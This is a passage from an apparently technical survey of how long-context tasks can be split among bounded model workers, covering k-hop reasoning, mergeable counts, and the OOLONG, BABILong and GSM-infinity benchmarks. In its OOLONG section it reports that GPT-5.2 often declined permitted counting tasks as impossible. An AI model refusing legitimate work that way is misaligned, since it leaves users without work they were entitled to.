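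In k-hop reasoning, the agents hold facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary", and the question links several facts in a chain, such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" The manager broadcasts the first link, the agent that has the fact replies, and the manager broadcasts the next link. This takes about k rounds regardless of the number of agents. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that every method needs at least about k messages in the worst case, and that the depth cannot be much lower than k. They consider the case where two agents hold all the facts on the path, then apply a two-party bound like the ones above.

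The two harder tasks differ in whether an agent can summarize its share of the input before hearing from the others. An agent with eight bits can reduce them to one, which is all the others will need. In pointer chasing, an agent with a thousand facts can't do this, because which fact matters depends on where the chain arrives. Until the agent learns that, it can only wait or send everything.

### Experiments with language models

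Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They ran most settings 100 times. The researchers wrote the rules for communication between the models, and the models only carried out individual steps. The baseline was a vote among eight copies of the model that each read the whole input.

For parity, the inputs were random strings of 16 to 512 bits. In one method, each worker took eight bits and a manager combined all the reports at once. In another, called prefix sum, the agents combined their results in groups of four, then repeated this with the combined results until one remained. Prefix sum was consistently the most accurate, and its lead over voting grew with the length of the string. As the theory predicts, the number of tokens along the longest path fell as communication increased. It rose slightly again at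 the highest levels of communication, where the models spent much of their output repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

Errors can still occur when the string is divided, and a single wrong bit anywhere in the tree flips the final answer. A second wrong bit flips it back. If each of M calls to the model is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the final answer is wrong with probability (1 − (1−2ε)^M)/2. For 256 bits combined in groups of four, M is 85. An error rate of 1% per call then makes the final answer wrong 41% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. At 0.1% per call, it is wrong about 8% of the time.

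For k-hop reasoning, a program generated 100, 200 or 500 facts from 50 names and 20 relations, and asked questions with 4 to 20 hops. Each worker received 20 facts. This method generally did better than the vote, and its advantage grew with the number of hops. With four hops, the vote sometimes did better. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that on short chains, the risk of a mistake in some round outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer list.

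The number of calls makes this plausible. With 500 facts there are 25 workers, so a 20-hop question takes 500 worker calls, and the right response to nearly all of them is "Not Found". If one call in a thousand goes wrong, about 39% of the questions will include at least one wrong reply. The researchers evidently expected such errors, because they repeatedly warn the workers in their instructions that the fact they are looking for is probably not in their list.

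On the needle-in-a-haystack test, the vote became less accurate as the text grew, while the accuracy of workers given 2,000-word pieces stayed level. On plain lists of keys and values, the two methods performed about equally up to 512 pairs, and dividing the list among workers was more accurate only for longer lists.

These results support the predicted ranking of methods, but they are weak evidence about what current systems can do. The models were small or middling even by the standards of 2025. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which tend to choose their own strategy and hide much of their working, because their steps would have been impossible to count. Five hundred one-line facts also fit easily into one model's context window, so the input had to be divided only because the experimenters required it. Most importantly for factored cognition, none of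 the models had to come up with the method. The wording of the question makes the method for following a chain of facts obvious, so the task mainly tests whether a group can carry out many dependent steps without a mistake.

### Composing whole tables

The workers can follow a long chain in fewer rounds, but they have to work out every chain at once. They first use σ to build the table of σ², which shows where each entry leads after two steps. For the eight slips it is 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→1, 5→7, 6→8, 7→6, 8→5. Each entry takes one lookup (slip 1 leads to 5, and looking up slip 5 gives 2). None of the lookups depends on the others, so eight people could do them at the same time. Applying σ² twice gives σ⁴, which sends 3 to 1, as before.

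Each round of this doubles the number of steps. With 64 entries, six rounds of 64 lookups produce σ^64 for every entry, or 384 lookups in total. Following the chain from one entry takes at most 64 lookups, but each has to wait for the one before. (It may take fewer, since the chain can return to its start, after which the rest is arithmetic. On a single ring of 64, σ^64 leaves every entry where it was, so a designer needs several rings of different sizes to make the question worth asking.)

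The number of lookups doubling needs rises quickly with the size of the table. For a million entries and 64 steps, it takes 6 million lookups to save 58 rounds. Doubling makes more sense when many questions use the same table. Someone who has stored σ, σ², σ^4 and so on up to σ^64 can answer a question about 100 steps with three lookups, because 100 = 64 + 32 + 4.

Two workers gain nothing from doubling. On the eight slips, every lookup needed for σ² crosses from one pile to the other, so the workers would have to exchange their tables in the first round, and either could then finish alone. Doubling helps when there are many workers and each can hold only a little. If each of 64 workers has one entry, the worker with entry x asks the worker with entry σ(x) where that one leads, and so learns σ²(x). Because σ is a permutation, each worker receives exactly one request per round. Each round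 doubles the number of steps a worker can look ahead, so six rounds of requests and replies are enough. This does not contradict the result that k-hop reasoning needs a depth of about k, because the proof places the whole path with two agents, which cannot happen when each agent has only one entry.

A worker who wants to follow only one chain can also split the question in half, by asking for σ^32(x) and then asking where another 32 steps lead from there. Repeating this split gives a tree with only six levels for 64 steps. At every level, though, the second sub-question needs the answer to the first, so the lookups at the bottom still happen one after another. A tree with few levels can therefore still require a long sequence of dependent steps. Iterated amplification may avoid this, since a model that has learned to give 32-step answers directly reduces the 64-step question to two calls.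 Christiano and colleagues used powers of permutations as a training task for this method.

### Following a chain inside one window

Researchers also give chains to a single model that can see the whole input. Leakage no longer matters, but depth does, because a transformer that answers immediately can perform only a limited number of sequential steps.

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, tested 17 models this way. Each input was a list of 1,000 to 630,000 tokens, made up of key-value pairs in which every key and value was a random 32-character identifier. To make a chain, the program replaced the key of one pair with the value of another, so that looking up one key gave the next. The chains had 2 to 25 steps. Because the identifiers are random, background knowledge and wording don't help, and a model can do little except follow the links or guess.

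Accuracy fell as either the lists or the chains got longer, and for many models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, it levelled off near zero on the longer lists. These scores are out of date, as every model in the test has had several successors. The differences between conditions are more lasting, because they separate the amount of searching from the order in which it has to happen. When Roberts and colleagues asked for the values of up to 25 unrelated keys, the number of keys made little difference to the stronger models. Following several chains at once also had little effect on their accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss with 25 chains. So these models could manage 25 lookups side by side, but their accuracy dropped as lookups were added to a single chain. This is the contrast between recall and k-hop reasoning again, but within one model.

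Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did much better when each link came later in the text than the one before it. This is probably because the models process text from left to right, and each position can draw only on what precedes it. A model can follow a forward chain as it reads, but in a backward chain it has already passed the next entry before anything marked that entry as important. The prompts did not explicitly encourage the models to reason, and the order would probably matter less for models that write out each step before looking for the next. Two tests with the same length and number of steps can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so a designer who wants to measure chain-following should randomise the order of the links, or at least report it.

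RULER, a better-known collection of long-context tasks from 2024, includes a related task called variable tracking. Assignments such as X2 = X1 are scattered through filler text, and the reader must list every variable that ends up with a certain value. Roberts and colleagues note that RULER reports results for this task within a wider set of experiments and doesn't analyze them in detail. If the text contains only one chain of assignments, a reader can get full marks by listing every variable, without following any links. Adding a second chain with a different value removes this shortcut.

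GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, fills the input with a long list of one-way links between randomly named points. One type of question asks for all the points that a search reaches after a given number of steps from a starting point. Several links may leave the same point, so the search spreads out and each step requires looking up a set of points. The lookups within a step can happen in parallel, but the steps must happen in order, so dividing the list among workers would still take one round per step. The other type asks which points link directly to a given one. This requires no chain of lookups, so workers can search their own parts of the list without waiting for each other and then combine the results.

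## When can a count over the whole input be divided?

Counting is easy to divide because each worker can finish their part without hearing from the others. In the first section's example, three workers hold nine ballots as A A B, B A B and A B A. They report 2–1, 1–2 and 2–1, which add up to five votes for A and four for B. The reports stay short as the input grows. If a thousand workers have a thousand ballots each, each worker needs only ten bits to report the votes for A, and the total fits in 20 bits.

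But the workers have to report counts rather than winners. Suppose the piles are A A B, A A B and B B B. B wins five to four overall, but if each worker reports only the most common letter in its pile, the reports are A, A and B, and A appears to win.

### Mergeable summaries

Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, in *Mergeable Summaries*, studied which summaries of data a team can combine in this way. They call a summary mergeable if two summaries of separate data sets can be turned into one summary of the combined data that is no larger and no less accurate than the method promises. Sums and maximums have this property. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) writes the condition as an equation. Without its accuracy parameter, it is

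S(D₁ ⊎ D₂) = merge(S(D₁), S(D₂)),

where S(D) is the summary of data set D, and ⊎ pools two data sets and keeps the duplicates. The merging step uses only the two summaries and never goes back to the data.

Sometimes a small change to what each worker reports makes the reports mergeable. Averages of 4 and 10 don't determine the overall average, but they do if each worker also sends its number of items. Sending the number of items isn't enough for medians. If one worker's median is 30 and another's is 50, the overall median is somewhere from 30 to 50, but the counts don't determine its exact value. The 2018 paper gives a more general example, the equi-depth histogram, which divides a list of numbers into ranges that each contain the same number of items. If two such histograms have overlapping ranges, they can't be combined accurately without more data.

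### Distinct items and the most frequent item

Suppose Alice has an apple, a pear and a fig, and Bob has a pear, a fig and a plum. Each has three kinds of fruit, and together they have four. If Bob had the same three kinds as Alice, the total would be three, and if he had none of hers, it would be six. Bob therefore can't work out the total from Alice's count alone, and she has to tell him which kinds she has.

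Suppose Alice sends Bob a message so that he can count the distinct kinds of item they hold between them. If there are a million possible kinds, her message can take a million bits, one for each kind. With any shorter code, two different sets that Alice might hold would share the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both. If the sets differ in size, one of those answers is wrong when Bob has no items. If they are the same size, one is wrong when Bob has a single item that belongs to only one of the sets. A count of a million ballots needs only 20 bits, so counting tasks can differ enormously in how much communication they require.

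Finding the most frequent item causes a similar problem. Suppose Alice has A A A B B and Bob has C C C B B. Alice's most frequent item is A and Bob's is C, but B is the most frequent overall, with four copies. Any item in a worker's pile might be the overall winner, so in the worst case the worker has to send a count for every different item. A table of these counts has only two entries when there are two candidates, but for a pile of a thousand different words it is longer than the pile, because it lists every word along with its count.

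If a small error is acceptable, workers can send much less. For example, each could send counts only for items that make up at least 1% of their pile, which is at most 100 items. Adding up these counts underestimates each item's total by less than 1% of the whole input, because any item a worker left out made up less than 1% of that worker's pile. The most common item therefore still has the highest total if its lead is at least 1% of the input.

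This simple method gets worse when a team combines its lists in several stages and trims them each time, because every stage can lose another 1%. *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (2017) describes summaries that avoid this. A team can merge them in any order, through any number of stages, without increasing their size or error. In one of the paper's examples, a company stores a summary for every hour over several years and merges the relevant ones to answer a question.

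RULER, the collection of long-context tests from the previous section, includes two tasks of this kind. In the common-words task, a fixed set of words appears much more often than the others, and the reader has to name that set. In the frequent-words task, frequencies fall steeply from the most frequent word down, and the reader has to name the top few. Because of these gaps in frequency, a team could usually solve both tasks with short lists. Neither task requires judgment about an item, since two words are either the same or different, and a short program can solve both exactly. A low score therefore suggests that the reader has trouble keeping a tally over a long text.

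### When items must be judged

Most counts that an overseer would care about require judgment about what to count. Suppose workers have to count the complaints in 1,000 customer messages, 200 of which are complaints, and they misjudge 5% of the complaints and 5% of the other messages. On average they miss 10 of the 200 complaints and wrongly count 40 of the 800 other messages, so the expected total is 190 + 40 = 230. This is 15% too high, even though merging the workers' counts adds no error.

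In general, with N items, T true positives and an error rate of ε in both directions, the expected count is

T + ε(N − 2T).

The errors cancel only if exactly half of the items are positive. When positive items are rare, there are many more chances to count a negative item by mistake than to miss a positive one. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were complaints, the expected count would be 59.

More data does not correct the overcount. If the errors are independent, the count of 230 has a standard deviation of about 7, so a single run might by luck come closer to 200. With 100,000 messages in the same proportions, the expected count is 23,000 against a true 20,000, and the standard deviation is only 69, so nearly every run will be about 15% too high.

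An experimenter who knows the error rate ε can correct the count by subtracting εN and dividing by 1 − 2ε, which gives (230 − 50)/0.9 = 200. But this requires measuring the error rate on similar items with known labels, and assumes the rate is the same everywhere. Having several copies of a model vote on each message removes random errors, but probably not mistakes that all the copies share.

A comparison can be correct even when the errors make an exact count practically impossible. A team that counts 230 complaints and 770 other messages still correctly concludes that complaints are in the minority. If both groups are mislabeled at the same rate, and that rate is below 50%, the larger group has the larger expected count.

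### How OOLONG works

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which counting depends on judging each item. Its inputs are meant to be more realistic than RULER's random repeated words, with items that are easy to judge one at a time. The synthetic part of the test starts from ten existing collections of labelled short texts, including text messages marked as spam or not, news headlines sorted into four topics, film reviews marked as positive or negative, and questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, such as a location or a number. The researchers used two collections for development and the other eight for the test.

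Some labels in these collections are wrong, and one wrong label can affect many answers. The researchers had two fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every item, and removed the items where both models disagreed with the original label. This removed at most 0.635% of any collection. One removed item was an app review labelled as positive in which the user complains that the app keeps closing.

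A program then builds each input as follows:

1. It picks a target length, which can be any power of two from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and estimates how many items fill 95% of it.
2. It chooses at random how common each label will be, so that a model cannot rely on knowing, for instance, how common spam usually is.
3. It draws items to match those proportions and gives each a date and a user ID. The labels stay hidden.
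4. It adds a short description of the task, the list of possible labels and the number of items, and puts the question at the end.

At 128,000 tokens, an input holds roughly 3,200 of the short questions, or 330 film reviews. The program makes two inputs of each length for every collection and generates 25 test questions about each input, for 400 per length.

The questions come in three types. Counting questions ask which label is most or least common, which of two labels is more common, or how many items have a certain label. User questions add a condition on the user IDs, for example by asking which user has the most items with a given label. Timeline questions involve dates, for example by asking in which month one label first outnumbered another. A few questions need no judgment, such as which user appears most often.

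Answers that are a label, a date, a user or a comparison have to match exactly. If the answer is a number, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.75, off by five 0.24 and off by ten 0.06. In the complaints example, a count of 230 instead of 200 would score about 0.0002. Labelling errors that would hardly matter to a business can therefore remove nearly all the credit.

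The ground truth is also slightly less certain than in a task made of coin flips, because the program counts labels that people or websites supplied. A wrong label survives the filter if either of the two models agrees with it. If one label in a thousand were still wrong, an input of 3,200 items would contain about three wrong labels, and a perfect reader would lose part of the credit on some questions.

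### What models scored on OOLONG

Bertsch and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 and added newer models. These are some of the scores on the synthetic part, out of 100:

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 |
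| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

The models' scores fell as the inputs grew, even though every input fit within their context windows. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those in the table, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

In many of the failures, the model gave no answer rather than a wrong count. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance without answering on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of a sample of 2,400 attempts. It tended to label the items one by one, a sound method that needed more space than it had. GPT-5.2 often declined the task as impossible. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. GPT-5.2 may have picked the easier questions, so these figures do not show which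 model counts better.

To separate labelling from counting, Bertsch and colleagues also gave four models the correct label for every item. The models then only had to find the relevant items and add them up, but their scores rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points. If labelling mistakes were accumulating, the gain should have been consistently larger on longer inputs, but it was not. The researchers conclude that finding and adding up the items is the bottleneck.

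The scoring rule weakens this inference somewhat for the number questions. A model that miscounts by 20 scores almost nothing, whether or not its labelling mistakes are corrected. The experiment shows that the models could not tally a long list reliably, but not that they labelled the items well enough to get an exact count.

Every question in the synthetic part can be answered from a table that counts the items for each combination of label, user and date. These tables can be merged, so a team of bounded workers could label a few items each and a program could add up their tables without error. The team's only mistakes would then be in labelling. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could in theory solve the task, but argue that real users paste in a long document and ask their question without splitting it up. They also built a second part from transcripts of real conversations,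 which is harder to split.

They describe OOLONG as high in both scope and dispersion, in Goldman and colleagues' terms. The scope is high, and the hidden labels add some dispersion. But the reason they give is that the items are spread over the whole input, and that spread adds no dispersion.

### Constant, linear and quadratic work

A model can handle a million-token input on one task and struggle with a far shorter input on another. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) therefore classifies tasks by how the necessary work grows with input length. Finding one needle takes a constant amount of work, in the sense that there is still only one fact to find when the input doubles. The work in OOLONG is linear because nearly every item contributes to the answer. The work is quadratic if the answer depends on nearly every pair of items. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000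 items and 1,999,000 among 2,000 items, about four times as many.

In these experiments, GPT-5's performance fell faster, and at shorter lengths, on tasks where the required work grows faster with input length. It continued to do well on needle tasks. It scored 44% on the OOLONG questions about answer types at 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1% on a pairwise version of the same material at 32,000 tokens. A system that let the model call itself on parts of the input did much better on the pairwise version.

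Pairwise work is also harder to divide. If ten workers have 100 items each, only 49,500 of the 499,500 pairs lie within a single worker's window. The other 90% are split between two workers. To check every pair directly, the team would have to combine each of the 45 pairs of windows, and splitting the input into smaller windows would create many more combinations to check.

### How OOLONG-Pairs asks for pairs

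The pairwise version, OOLONG-Pairs, consists of 20 questions about pairs of users. The simplest is to list all pairs in which both users have at least one item labeled "numeric value" or "location". Others set a different condition for each user. In one, the first user needs at least two "numeric value" items, and the second needs at least one "location" item and one "human being" item.

Zhang and colleagues ask for the list of pairs because the number of pairs can often be calculated without looking at any pair. If 40 users meet the condition in the simplest question, a worker needs only that count to calculate that there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.

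The same approach works when the two users have to meet different conditions. If a users meet condition P, b users meet condition Q, and c of them meet both, the number of pairs is

ab − c − c(c−1)/2.

The product ab counts every way to choose one user for P and one for Q. Subtracting c removes the cases where both are the same user, and the last term removes the second count of each pair in which both users meet both conditions. With a = 30, b = 20 and c = 5, the result is 600 − 5 − 10 = 585 pairs, calculated from three totals without checking each pair.

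Listing the pairs rules out this calculation, but the number of judgments still grows only linearly, even though the list grows quadratically. This is because all 20 questions set conditions that each user meets or fails independently of any other user. A team can label every item once, merge the results into a table for each user, and let a program write out the pairs. OOLONG-Pairs is therefore a hard test for a model that has to write a very long answer itself, but a much easier one for a team that can run code.

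Errors in identifying users do have a larger effect when the answer is a list of pairs. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed. If a team finds 36 of the 40 qualifying users and adds no wrong ones, it lists 630 of the 780 correct pairs, so it misses 10% of the users but 19% of the pairs.

A question such as "which two of these statements contradict each other?" would require judging the statements in pairs, because each may be reasonable by itself and no fixed set of labels is guaranteed to reveal the conflict. An overseer who checks a long design for inconsistencies faces this kind of question, but OOLONG-Pairs does not test it.

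### Three ways to lose accuracy

Even when a task divides cleanly, splitting it makes sense only if the team makes fewer mistakes than one model would make with the whole input. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, propose a framework for this comparison. It divides a team's shortfall into three parts:

- Task loss comes from dependence between chunks, the pieces of input that the workers receive. It is what the team would lose even if every worker sent the best possible report in the required format and someone combined the reports in the best possible way.
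- Aggregation loss comes from faulty merging. It is the further loss when the actual manager receives those same perfect reports.
- Model loss comes from workers' mistakes within their own chunks, which tend to increase with the length of the chunk.

For each part, the framework takes the ratio of the score after the loss to the score before it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, perfect reports with perfect merging score 0.9, the actual manager gets 0.72 from the same reports, and the workers' actual reports bring the score down to 0.54. The three ratios are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54. Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum, so that

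L_system = L_task + L_aggregation + L_model.

In the earlier examples, reporting only the leader in each pile of ballots causes a task loss, as does reporting only the number of kinds of fruit. Misjudging complaints causes a model loss. Task loss depends on the format of the reports, and in the ballot example it disappears when the workers send counts instead.

Xu and colleagues then prove that splitting wins on long enough inputs under two assumptions. First, the single model's loss divided by the input length T must increase without limit. Second, the team must use chunks of a fixed size, and the loss each chunk adds, including the loss from merging, must stay below a constant. The team's loss then grows at most in proportion to T, so beyond some length the single model has a higher loss.

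The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, and those assumptions can fail. For example, if an exact count of distinct items has to go through reports of a fixed size, the loss per chunk isn't guaranteed to stay below a constant. The team could also beat the single model while both are nearly always wrong. The loss is a logarithm, so if it grows in proportion to the length, the score shrinks exponentially. A loss of 0.01 per chunk leaves a score of 37% after 100 chunks and 0.005% after 1,000.

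The evidence that loss grows faster than linearly with input length is mixed. In one task, models had to find a value by its key. In another, they had to find, say, the second-smallest number in a long random list. When the input doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the first task dropped from 91% to 15%, a twentyfold increase in loss. GPT-4o found every value at both lengths. On the second task, its accuracy fell from 54% to 33%, so its loss rose from 0.62 to 1.11, which is less than double.

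### Splitting in practice

Splitting can work well at a particular length even if the assumptions about very long inputs are doubtful. Xu and colleagues gave models 128,000 tokens either at once or in chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, with another copy of the same model as manager. These are their scores out of 100, using the best chunk size for each:

| Task | Model | Whole input | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
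| Find a value by its key | GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 100 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 15 | 100 |
| Find a number by its rank | GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 55 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 9 | 57 |
| Answer open questions | GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 42 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 63 |
| Name a masked speaker | GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 18 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 18 | 17 |

On the number task, both of these models scored higher with chunks than the stronger GPT-4o did with the whole list (33). Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the results slightly exaggerates the benefit of splitting, but the gains on the first two tasks are far too large for that to explain them. The models are from 2024, and newer ones handle long inputs better, so the input length at which splitting starts to help has probably increased.

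Medium-sized chunks often worked best. Llama-3.1-70B scored 47 on the number task with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 57 with 16,000 and 39 with 64,000. Small chunks are easier to read but leave the manager with more reports to combine. For question answering and summarising, Xu and colleagues could usually find a chunk size close to the best by trying each size on five documents.

The number task also tolerates many mistakes. At 1,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini found the right number only 71% of the time. At that rate, the team would almost never have succeeded if all 128 chunks had to be right, as they do for parity unless errors happen to cancel. But it scored 49. Most chunks do not contain the number that decides the answer, so a worker who overlooks a number usually does no harm. A worker spoils the result only by missing one of the few extreme values or reporting one that isn't there.

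The number task can be divided only if the workers are given the right question. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in the list 3, 8, 9, 4, 5, 7, and the answer is 4. If one worker gets 3, 8, 9 and another gets 4, 5, 7, and each reports the second-smallest number in its part, the manager receives 8 and 5 and has no way to find the 4. If each reports the two smallest, the manager receives 3, 8, 4 and 5 and can pick out the 4. Xu and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrite the original question into instructions for the workers and the manager, and it changed the workers' question in this way. Its instructions also led to better scores than giving the workers the original question.

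The result is encouraging for factored cognition because a model came up with the decomposition itself. Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction in aggregation loss. By their definitions, though, a report format that leaves out the needed number causes a task loss, which no manager could make up for. They acknowledge that the three losses cannot be measured directly from scores, so their experiments rely on indirect signs such as the effect of chunk size.

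Naming the masked speaker is the one task where splitting did not help. One character's name is hidden in a long dialogue script, and the model has to work out who it is from how the characters interact. Llama-3.1-70B got 4% right with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 17% with chunks of 64,000, so cutting the script into smaller pieces lost useful information. Xu and colleagues take this as a case where task loss dominates. But the model got only 18% right with the whole script, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy a more capable model would lose from splitting.

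## How are puzzles with planted dependencies built?

In the first section's puzzle about the stolen ledger, no single clue names the thief, but one of them gives something away. A worker who reads only page 290 learns that Ada was at sea, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in three to one in two. A designer who wants every window to be useless by itself has to plan the clues together, usually in this order:

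1. Draw a hidden structure at random, such as a graph of who knows whom, a timeline of movements or a set of equations.
2. Compute the answer from that structure.
3. Write each fact as a sentence.
4. Place facts that depend on each other more than a window apart, with filler in between.
5. Add distractors, which are sentences that look like clues but don't affect the answer.
6. Check that exactly one answer fits all the facts.

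### A puzzle in three windows

Ada, Ben and Cleo each own one coat. One coat is red, one green and one blue. One of the three stole a ledger while wearing their own coat. There are six ways to match the coats to the people and three coats the thief could have worn, which makes 18 possible worlds. The program picks one of them at random, with equal chances. This table gives the thief in each world:

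| Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's coats | Thief wore red | Thief wore green | Thief wore blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
| red, blue, green | Ada | Cleo | Ben |
| green, red, blue | Ben | Ada | Cleo |
| green, blue, red | Cleo | Ada | Ben |
| blue, red, green | Ben | Cleo | Ada |
| blue, green, red | Cleo | Ben | Ada |

Suppose the program picks the last row and a green coat, so the thief is Ben. It then writes six sentences and puts two in each window:

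- Window 1: Ada's coat is not red. Ada's coat is not green.
- Window 2: Ben's coat is not red. The watchman's coat is red.
- Window 3: The thief's coat was not red. The thief's coat was not blue.

The watchman is a distractor. Someone with all three windows can work out that Ada's coat is blue, so Ben's must be green, and the thief wore green.

Window 1 leaves the six worlds in the last two rows, and each person is the thief in two of them. Window 2 rules out the two rows in which Ben's coat is red, which leaves twelve worlds, four for each person. Window 3 leaves the six worlds in the green column, again two for each. Combining windows gives these counts:

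| What the worker has read | Worlds left | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Window 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Window 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Windows 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Windows 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No window leaks, because every row of the first table names each person once and every column names each person twice. Windows 1 and 2 rule out only whole rows, and window 3 rules out only whole columns, so the remaining cells still name each person equally often. A window that rules out both some rows and some columns can leave some people named more often than others.

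A small change can make one window leak information about the answer. Suppose window 3 ends with "The thief's coat was not blue, and neither was Ben's." The puzzle still has one solution, so it passes the check in step 6. But window 3 alone now leaves only four worlds, and Ben is the thief in two of them. A worker who has read only that window can name Ben and be right half the time. The leak looks small in bits, because the worker's uncertainty falls only from 1.58 bits to 1.5. To catch such mistakes, the designer has to count the remaining worlds for every window as well as for the full text.

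Counting worlds gives the right odds only if the program is equally likely to write the same sentences in each of them. In general, the probability of an answer a, given a window W, is

P(a | W) ∝ Σ P(w) · P(W | w),

where the sum runs over the worlds w in which the answer is a. If the program always made the thief the subject of window 2's only real clue, the count for that window would still be four, four and four. But anyone who had seen a few solved puzzles could read the thief's name straight from it. The program therefore has to decide whose coat to describe, and where, without using the answer.

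### Facts hidden in books

Most published generators are meant to test one model that reads the whole input, so their designers had little reason to check separate windows. Their puzzles still show other ways a puzzle can fail.

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) builds on bAbI, an older set of 20 simple reasoning tasks. In bAbI, a program simulates people who move between places and handle objects, describes each event in a sentence such as "Mary travelled to the office," and then asks where someone or something is. BABILong scatters these sentences through the text of real books, adding book sentences in their original order until the input reaches the length the experimenter chose. The experimenter also chooses the task, which determines how many facts the answer needs. Ready-made sets have inputs of up to 10 million tokens.

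The scores are from 2024 and mainly of historical interest. On questions that needed one fact, most of the 34 models stayed above 85% accuracy only up to about 4,000 tokens. On questions that needed two, every model fell below 85% as soon as book text surrounded the facts. Kuratov and colleagues concluded that popular models made effective use of only 10–20% of their context. Questions that needed several facts were hard even without book text. The median model then got 99% on one-fact questions, 64% on two-fact questions and 38% on three-fact questions.

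The planted sentences are also easy to recognise. bAbI has a small stock of names and objects, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the task can quickly learn which words distinguish a planted fact from the book around it. This may partly explain why a model with only 137 million parameters and an added memory, trained on these tasks, could handle inputs of up to 50 million tokens. Distractor facts that use the same vocabulary partly solve this problem, because the model still has to work out which of Mary's movements matters.

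A puzzle can still require connecting several facts even when those facts stand out from the surrounding text. Kuratov and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a search system picks out the passages most similar to the question and a model reads only those. For "Where is the milk?" the search may find "Mary got the milk there" but miss "Mary travelled to the hallway", which doesn't mention milk. On questions that needed two or three facts, this method did worse than random guessing.

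The reverse problem occurs when a question shares words with the fact that answers it, because a model can then find the fact by matching words. *NoLiMa*, another test with facts planted in long texts, avoids this by minimizing the overlap. The question might be "Which character has been to Egypt?" and the planted fact "Tomas photographed the pyramids at Giza." Word matching no longer helps, but the reader needs outside knowledge. The answer is also less certain than one a program computes, because it depends on readers drawing the same inference.

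### Distractors that belong to the puzzle

Filler from a book is obviously irrelevant to a puzzle. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead makes distractors out of the puzzle itself. Its program draws a random graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow leads from a quantity to one computed from it. The program picks one quantity to ask about, finds the shortest solution and turns the graph into a school arithmetic problem. For example, South Zoo has 4 lions and twice as many monkeys, and the question is how many animals it has. The text never mentions adding, so the reader has to know that the total is a sum.

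To make the problem longer, the program adds sentences defining quantities that depend on the ones in the solution, such as "The number of parrots in Hill Zoo equals the number of monkeys in South Zoo plus 3." This sentence mentions a quantity the reader needs, in the same style as the real clues. But the number of parrots depends on the number of monkeys, not the other way around, so the parrots can't affect the answer. The experimenter can therefore set the length of the text separately from the number of operations needed to solve the problem.

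Zhou and colleagues compared these distractors with the filler in RULER's variable-tracking task. On that task, with about 8,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-70B scored 100% when it read everything, and a retrieval system that could search repeatedly scored 98% while limited to about 2,000 retrieved tokens. On the arithmetic problems, the search could not separate the necessary statements from the distractors, and reading the whole text worked much better. A bounded worker has the same difficulty, since nothing in a window full of such statements shows which ones matter. The team has to work backwards from the question, as in pointer chasing.

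Accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve as the number of operations grew. On the hardest set without distractors, GPT-4o dropped below 50% at 18 operations and DeepSeek-R1 at 100. Distractors lowered scores sharply. DeepSeek-V3's overall score, the area under its accuracy curve, fell from 3,606 without them to 935 in texts of 8,000 tokens and 314 in texts of 32,000. These models date from early 2025 or before, but the test is still in use. *TrajLong* (October 2026) includes it among six long-context tests.

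Michelangelo (Vodrahalli et al., 2024) is a set of tests in which the model has to recover a structure from a long input and answer a question about it. In its best-known task, MRCR, the input is a long conversation with many similar requests, and the model has to reproduce one particular response. For example, a user might ask for a poem about penguins four times, and the model might have to reproduce the second poem. The other three are distractors that differ from the right one mainly in their position. A worker with one penguin poem in their window can't know whether it is the second until the workers with earlier windows report how many they have. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses MRCR as a harder replacement for the needle-in-a-haystack test.

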